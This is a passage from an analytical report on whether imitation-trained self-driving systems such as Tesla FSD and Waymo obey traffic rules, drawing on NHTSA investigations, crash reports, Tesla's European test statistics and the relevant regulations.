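Another weakness of simulated trials is that they bound the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulator never shows a traffic light against a low sun or half hidden by a lorry, 30,000 clean runs are no evidence of how the model handles those conditions. Cao and colleagues found that replacing real images with rendered copies of the same scenes lowered LTF's planning score only slightly, from 62.3 to 61.0. But they checked whether the network could recognise vehicles, walkways and the drivable area, not the colour of traffic lights, and they don't claim that their scores predict performance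 on real roads. A simulator is better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare, since a tester can fill it with the situations most likely to cause them.

The calculation is also correct only if the rule check detects every violation. If it misses one in five, the tester needs about 37,500 encounters with no detected violation instead of 30,000.

Strictly speaking, the count also applies to only one version of the model, so a developer who retrains it can't simply add the earlier encounters to the new version's total.

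## What do road records and regulators' files show?

Cars on public roads meet far more red lights and stop signs than any test can provide, but the public records come mostly from complaints and crashes. These records can show which rules the cars break but not how often, because companies don't publish how many lights and signs their cars passed lawfully.

The records also differ in strength as evidence. A driver's complaint is an allegation. A manufacturer's crash report to the regulator is stronger, because the manufacturer can check it against data from the car. A finding is a conclusion the regulator reaches after investigating. None of the US files described here contains a finding that training data caused an offence.

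### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into traffic offences by Teslas running FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) for the investigation puts the number of cars at 2,882,566 and lists 58 incidents. Of these, 44 came from complaints to the agency and 14 from media reports and crash reports that manufacturers must file. The 58 incidents include 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

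| Reported behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, not stopping fully, or misreading the light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering oncoming lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane that goes straight | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports describe more than one of these, so the rows overlap.

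Besides citing complaints, NHTSA says it has identified incidents in which FSD's commands "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". This is its reason for opening the case, not the result. The case, PE25012, is a preliminary evaluation, which Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes as a check for a possible safety defect. If the evidence suggests a real and significant problem, the agency moves to an engineering analysis. Reuters (2025) reported that a recall could follow if NHTSA finds safety risks.

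Because the person in the driver's seat remains legally responsible, NHTSA is also examining whether FSD breaks rules so unexpectedly that the driver can't step in. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene, while regulators say many drivers in accidents reported having no warning.

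Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suspect that the fault was repeatable. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. Training targets that include movement from after the light changed, as in Chang and colleagues' simulator experiment, could teach a model to do this, as could a habit of following another lane's light. A map error or a misread signal could also cause it, even if the demonstrations had no faults.

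NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem at Joppa, but doesn't say how. A corrected map entry would fix only that junction, while retraining might also help at similar ones, so the repair is weak evidence about how the cars drive in the rest of the country.

### What the regulator asked Tesla

By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, a total of 80, up from 58. Electrek (2026) describes this as a 60% increase, but it is 38%. The increase is weak evidence that FSD was getting worse, since news of an investigation can prompt more drivers to complain.

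NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, sets out eleven requests. Four of them would help most in finding a cause:

- For every month, Tesla must give the miles driven with FSD on and off.
- For every crash, it must supply a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. This has to show how the system classified the lights, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, whether the map disagreed, and what the car planned to do.
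- Tesla must describe every relevant change to the system, with the reason for it and the expected effect.
- It must give its own assessment of the causes.

The timelines could show whether the system misread a red light or read it correctly and still planned to cross. In the second case, engineers would have reason to look for a shortcut in the training data.

No request in the letter mentions training data by name, but the letter defines the system under investigation to include data that contribute to its performance, so a full answer about causes or changes might have to discuss retraining. The public may never see that answer. In NHTSA's older investigation of FSD in poor visibility, Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents online were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

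Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could process about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). It had to check them because its keyword searches had returned many records unrelated to traffic violations. NHTSA later gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes, and until 17 April to provide the crash timelines.

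That last memo, dated 20 March 2026, contains no finding, and no later decision to close or upgrade PE25012 appears to be public. Reports that NHTSA upgraded its FSD investigation refer to a separate case about poor visibility, PE24031, which the agency moved to an engineering analysis.

### A death at a stop sign

On 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, according to a police spokesman. The crash killed the Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field. Local news reports didn't mention driver assistance.

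Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report that Tesla filed with NHTSA, in which Tesla marked the car's driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Manufacturers must file such a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

The filing is good evidence that driver assistance was in use, but it's unclear from Lambert's headline whether the system was FSD or Autopilot. Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, keeps the car in its lane and away from the vehicle ahead, but its basic version doesn't stop for signs. If Autopilot was on, stopping was entirely the driver's job, and the crash is not evidence of what an end-to-end model had learned. If FSD was on, investigators would still need to know whether it detected the sign and whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

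When Lambert wrote, the crash was still under investigation. It was apparently not among the 58 incidents that prompted PE25012, since NHTSA counted no deaths in those. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe more cases with redacted records and the same question about the system.

### School zones and school buses

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat who can be expected to correct an offence. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that 1,000 vehicles are involved and reports no crashes.

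Three of the four incidents counted in the file are the social-media videos included in the petition, and the fourth appears to be the petition itself. NHTSA has yet to decide whether to investigate, and its decision is due around 21 January 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

School zones would be a hard case for behaviour cloning because the lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights flash. A network can learn to connect the lower speed to those hours or lights only if the recorded drivers slowed down. But a robotaxi might also take its limit from a map or a programmed setting, so even a confirmed speeding offence wouldn't show that the demonstrations caused it.

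In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because their software could let them pass a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. Some cars had slowed or stopped before driving on. Waymo carried out the recall through a software update.

US press reports say that Waymo also collected data with the school district in Austin, Texas, and that violations there continued afterwards. If so, the recordings did not fix the problem quickly, which is a warning for developers who expect a few staged examples to teach a rare rule. But it isn't clear from these reports whether Waymo's cars were running software that used the data by then. Buses parked for a recording session may also look different from buses that stop in traffic, with children crossing and other cars in the way.

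Waymo's cars are also a poor test of what a pure end-to-end model learns. In December 2025, Waymo described a large model that it trains end to end but that keeps explicit descriptions of objects and lanes between its parts. A separate onboard program checks the paths that the model proposes. The cars use laser scanners, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras. A school-bus offence could therefore come from the model, the map or the checking program.

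### Tesla's case in Europe

In the Article 39 dashboard, its evidence for European regulators, Tesla lists FSD's obedience to traffic rules and signals among the "natural emergent properties" of imitating good drivers. Tesla also says that the network chooses its path by continuous probabilistic optimisation, and calls this incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

This is a reasonable description of the network but a weak argument against rules. A regulator can measure whether a car stopped before the line without knowing how the network made it stop. Tesla's five requests for exemptions from UN Regulation 171 cover manoeuvres that the system starts by itself on motorways, the same manoeuvres on other roads, manoeuvres while the driver is inattentive, sideways acceleration, and speed. Only the request on speed would let the car exceed a limit set by traffic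 law.

Study 7 provides the main evidence on individual rules. Between June and November 2025, cars running FSD made 611 drives on six fixed routes, in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Each encounter with a light, sign or other listed feature counted as a test. The car failed if the safety driver had to take over to keep the drive safe or prevent an offence.

| Feature | Tests | Failed | Pass rate |
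|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| School zone | 652 | 3 | 99.5% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Motorway exit | 861 | 51 | 94.1% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Bus lane to stay out of | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.0% |

The overall rate looks high partly because more than half the tests were at crosswalks and ordinary intersections. The safety driver had to take over in about one in 14 encounters with stop signs and one in 40 with traffic lights. Multiplying each route's length by its number of runs gives a total of about 22,900 km, or one failed test every 10 km. There may have been fewer takeovers than failed tests, since one takeover at a junction could count as a failure for both the intersection and its traffic light.

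A pass doesn't guarantee that the car obeyed the law. Tesla's criteria mention compliance, but a test fails only when the safety driver intervenes. If the driver let the car roll slowly over the line at an empty junction, the test would still count as a pass. The dashboard doesn't give the cars' lowest speeds at the signs.

#### What the clean record bounds

Tesla reports no safety-critical events in any of these tests. If the tests were independent, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below about 1 in 78,000 tests. That bound applies to FSD with a trained safety driver who stepped in thousands of times, not to the network driving alone.

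The tests are also far from independent, because the cars kept passing the same signs. Tesla reports the results by weather and time of day in separate blocks, apparently one for each city. The ratios within these blocks suggest that the routes contain only about 21 different stop signs and that the cars passed each one about 130 times.

Tesla's 95% confidence interval for stop signs, 91.9% to 93.9%, assumes that every pass is an independent trial. If results at the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,707 tests provide only as much information as about 42 independent tests, and the interval widens to roughly 81% to 98%.

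A single location can account for many failures. One block includes 113 daytime tests at motorway exits, apparently all at the same exit, and the car failed 26 of them. Across all cities, it still passed 94% of exit tests.

Tesla says it did not train FSD on these routes, which makes the study better evidence of generalisation than a test on streets from the training data. But Tesla chose the routes and drove them for six months. If its engineers changed the software after seeing failures there, the later results would be less independent, even if the training set contained no clips from the routes.

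Testing on fixed routes also misses situations that didn't arise during the drives. Tesla's list of scenarios doesn't include a police officer directing traffic, an ambulance approaching from behind, or a temporary sign that contradicts the permanent one. The study ended in November, so it couldn't cover much snow. Customers may react later than trained safety drivers, so the lack of dangerous events in the study might not hold for customers.

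### What the law asks for

RDW's provisional approval of April 2026 applies to the Netherlands. Under Article 39, other EU countries can choose to accept it while the European Commission decides whether to authorise it for the whole Union. RDW allowed the system with a supervising driver, but did not rule on whether copying good drivers teaches every traffic rule.

Under American law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually acts after a possible defect appears, so its files begin with complaints and crashes.

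UN rules differ depending on whether a person or the system is driving. Regulation 171 covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system itself to follow the traffic rules of the country it is in. The UN's newer, more general rules for automated driving rely heavily on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. They also require the manufacturer to manage safety throughout development and monitor its vehicles after release.

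Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This rules out average driving as a benchmark, so a developer can't argue that a car may roll through stop signs because most people do. The Act also counts a vehicle as driving legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A developer therefore has to estimate how often its vehicles will commit infractions, and somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable.

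None of these laws specifies which clips to include in a training set. The closest guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. Developers who follow it set requirements for their datasets, look for faults in the data that could make the vehicle unsafe, verify the data against the requirements, and manage changes to the dataset.

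To apply the specification to stop signs, a developer could set written quotas for clips of full stops at empty junctions and record any gaps. The specification is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and good records don't prove that the trained network learned the rule. But they would let an investigator see whether the developer had looked for the missing clips.

### Are road statistics enough?

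Some developers think a trained model needs a separate program that tests each path against programmed rules before the car follows it. If a path crosses a stop line while the light for that lane is red, the program rejects it and either picks another or brakes.

In its European file, Tesla argues that FSD should be judged as a whole system, by its results. It says FSD's safety also depends on driver monitoring, warnings and education, so assessing its manoeuvres alone would be a "fundamental mischaracterization". In Tesla's North American data for 2025, cars on FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

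This point has some merit. People care about rules mainly because they prevent harm, and a checking program can also cause harm. A program that misclassifies a green light as red will make the car brake in front of following traffic. Checking programs also share the problems of written rules, such as vague wording, missing exceptions and conflicts.

Tesla's comparison of collision rates can't show whether FSD obeys the rules. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything doesn't affect the collision rate, and when a driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, the avoided collision counts in FSD's favour. Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and describes the results as associations, not causal estimates.

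Small studies can provide very little evidence of safety, even when their results look reassuring. Tesla reports about 994,000 miles of FSD testing in Europe without a collision due to FSD's performance. Based on the rates Tesla gives for European customers driving manually with active safety features, about one collision would be expected over the same distance and mix of roads. A system no safer than those customers would therefore have no collisions more than a third of the time. Tesla's trained operators drove almost twice as far manually, also without a collision.

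In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, made a similar argument for formal rules. They calculated that test driving alone would have to cover about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes at most one death in a billion hours. They also argued that a software change could mean starting again. They proposed defining safe behaviour mathematically and having the car check its decisions against the definition. Their rules mostly concern distances and right of way, but the same reasoning applies to traffic lights.

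*TrafficSignBench* offers some experimental support, since CaRL with programmed rules outperformed the planner fine-tuned on demonstrations. But those rules received the correct identity of every sign, and on the road the checking program also has to detect the sign.

Such a program helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a model would run 1 red light in 1,000, and the program catches 99% of unlawful paths when it detects that the light is red. If it detects every red light, the rate falls to 1 in 100,000. But if 60% of the model's errors come from missed lights and the program relies on the same detector, it will miss those lights too, and the rate falls only to about 1 in 1,700. A second detector or a map that lists the lights would make the program's errors more independent of the model's.

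A developer who doesn't trust a program to control the car could still run it in the background. The program would log every light and sign it detected and every path it would have rejected, and reviewers could check a sample of both for mistakes. The developer could then count offences per encounter with a light or sign, which neither Tesla's collision rates nor the complaints filed with NHTSA provide.
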